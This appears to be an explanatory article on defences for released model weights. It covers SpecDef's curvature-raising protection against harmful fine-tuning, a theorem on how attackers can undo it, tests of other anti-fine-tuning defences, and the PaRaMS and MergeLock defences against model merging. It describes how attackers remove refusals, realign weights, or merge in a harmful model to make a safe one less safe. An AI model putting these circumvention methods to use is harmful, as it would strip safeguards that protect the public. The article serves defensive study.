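
SpecDef raises the curvature by making the weights as uneven as possible, the reverse of balancing, which lowers it by evening them out. In a chain of three weights of 1 that should copy an input of 1, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 3. Raising the middle weight to 1,000 and adding a compensating weight of 0.001 after it leaves the output unchanged but raises the eigenvalue to about 1,000,002. The output variance caused by absolute noise in the weights rises by the same factor.

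This conflict isn't specific to one example, because the curvature that limits the learning rate also determines the effect of noise. If λ is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue at a minimum, the learning rate must stay below

η = 2/λ

and small absolute noise of variance s² raises the average loss by at least about

s²λ/2 = s²/η

The lower the learning rate a defender forces on an attacker, the more noise damages the model. If η is 0.000001, noise with s = 0.001 raises the loss by at least 1, which multiplies a language model's perplexity by 2.7 or more. Both formulas are approximations, and the first applies to plain gradient descent rather than Adam, so the exact numbers will differ in a real model. But forcing a low learning rate requires high curvature in the loss, and high curvature makes the model less robust to noise, so the same weights can't provide both protections.

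The argument uses one loss for both effects, but a model could in principle have high curvature for a loss on harmful answers and low curvature for a loss on ordinary text. Such a model would resist harmful training, tolerate noise when handling ordinary text and still allow useful fine-tuning. SpecDef does not separate the two curvatures. Rosati and colleagues suggest matching particular singular values to particular kinds of data, which would be a step in that direction.

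### Accidents and attackers

Rosati and colleagues recommend SpecDef only for safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the protection, and not for security against people who are. It can be used to prevent harmless fine-tuning from accidentally removing a model's refusals, or to stop a model from learning unsafe behaviour that its training happens to reward.

Even there, the protection is crude. Fine-tuning a protected model on recipes breaks it rather than making it less safe, and the user will probably switch to another model. SpecDef suits a model that people are meant to use exactly as released. It guards against only one kind of accident and makes the model more vulnerable to rounding and to noise in the stored weights.

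A theorem limits what any defence of this type can achieve against attackers. Under standard assumptions about the data and activation functions, a method can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices. An attacker with enough knowledge can then make the model trainable again, with effort that grows linearly with the size of the model. Choosing a larger α increases this effort only slowly. Rosati and colleagues confirmed this in experiments. They conclude that such defences may deter people with little skill or money but not a state that wants to build weapons.

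The theorem doesn't cover other kinds of protection. For security, Rosati and colleagues point to hardware that verifies which software is running, and to forms of encryption that let people use a model without seeing its weights. They also exclude attackers who have the resources to train a new model, either from scratch or on the protected model's answers. No function-preserving change could stop attackers from training on those answers, since the answers stay the same.

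No independent test of SpecDef seems to have been published. In the closest later work, *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) classified fifteen other defences against harmful fine-tuning and tested six of them on four open models. They trained for three epochs, longer than most such tests, and measured harmfulness and capability throughout. In all 72 runs, the protected model was more harmful at the end than at release. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the protected models became almost as harmful as the unprotected one. However, a defence called VAA kept harmfulness low in one of the four models, and in some runs the model became harmful only as it lost its general abilities.

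Zloczower and colleagues argue that each defence is designed for a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a few simulated training steps, and stops working once the attacker goes further. This criticism doesn't apply directly to SpecDef, which involves no simulated attack. But testing SpecDef their way would show what happens when an attacker keeps training after the model's perplexity has doubled, which the existing evidence doesn't cover.

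### Defences against model merging

People can also combine models without training them. Model merging averages the weights of two fine-tuned copies of the same original model, or adds up the changes that fine-tuning made to each. The merged model often has the skills of both. Merging can also let someone copy a company's work in breach of its licence. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) add in *Model Unmerging* that an attacker could make a safe model less safe by merging a harmful one into it.

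Merging depends on the two models having similar weights as well as similar functions. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both copy their input, but their average, (5.5, 0.55), multiplies it by about 3. A developer can therefore disrupt merging by releasing equivalent weights that are far from the originals.

*Disrupting Model Merging* (Wei, Yu and Sakuma, 2025) proposed the first defence of this kind, PaRaMS. It reorders the neurons in each feed-forward layer to move the weights as far as possible from those of the original model. In the attention layers, it multiplies the coordinates of the queries and values by random factors and compensates in the keys and the output matrix.

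A version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to recognize emotions in text had an accuracy of 99.8% with or without PaRaMS. After it was merged with another version of Llama 2, its accuracy was 97.6% without PaRaMS and 21.4% with it. The effect was weaker when only LoRA adapters were merged, whose weights PaRaMS can rescale but not reorder. Accuracy then fell from 96.1% to 52.7%.

PaRaMS was much less effective against someone who knew how it worked. In a test on image classifiers, merged models were 84.1% accurate without protection and 7.1% with PaRaMS, but an informed user could restore their accuracy to 80.3%. Wei and colleagues reduced this to 64.4% by also setting a random 10% of the weights to zero. That step changes the function, and it lowered the protected model's own accuracy from 97.5% to 96.3%.

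Wang and colleagues' method, MergeLock, uses the larger set of symmetries in attention. It inserts random invertible matrices and their inverses between queries and keys and between values and outputs, instead of scaling each coordinate. The table shows the average accuracy after merging a protected image classifier with each of seven unprotected ones. "Recovery" means the user tried to realign the two models' weights before merging, without any training data.

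| Task of the protected model | No protection | PaRaMS | PaRaMS, after recovery | MergeLock | MergeLock, after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes (SUN397) | 78.1% | 5.9% | 77.8% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 88.9% | 15.3% | 88.9% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 90.8% | 10.8% | 90.8% | 7.1% | 22.5% |

PaRaMS and MergeLock both ruined merging for an unsuspecting user, but only MergeLock still worked after the attempted recovery. The comparison is somewhat biased towards MergeLock, because Wang and colleagues' recovery method couldn't reverse every kind of change it makes. A later paper, *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging* (Guo et al., 2026), disputes MergeLock's security, reporting that it shares geometric weaknesses with PaRaMS and a third method, MergeBarrier.

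MergeLock also has fewer matrices to choose from in most current language models, because RoPE rules out nearly all of those it would insert between queries and keys, though not those between values and outputs.

According to *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026), PaRaMS and MergeLock need access to all of a model's weights, so they don't suit developers who release only an adapter. The paper proposes building the protection into fine-tuning instead. Wei and colleagues did protect adapters by rescaling them, though with the weaker results above. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025) states that PaRaMS slightly reduces accuracy on the original task. This matches the version that sets weights to zero, but not the results Wei and colleagues report for the exact version.

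Reordering neurons has none of SpecDef's side effects, but it does not hinder fine-tuning. Gradient descent and Adam update a reordered network exactly as they would the original, so an attacker can remove its refusals just as quickly.
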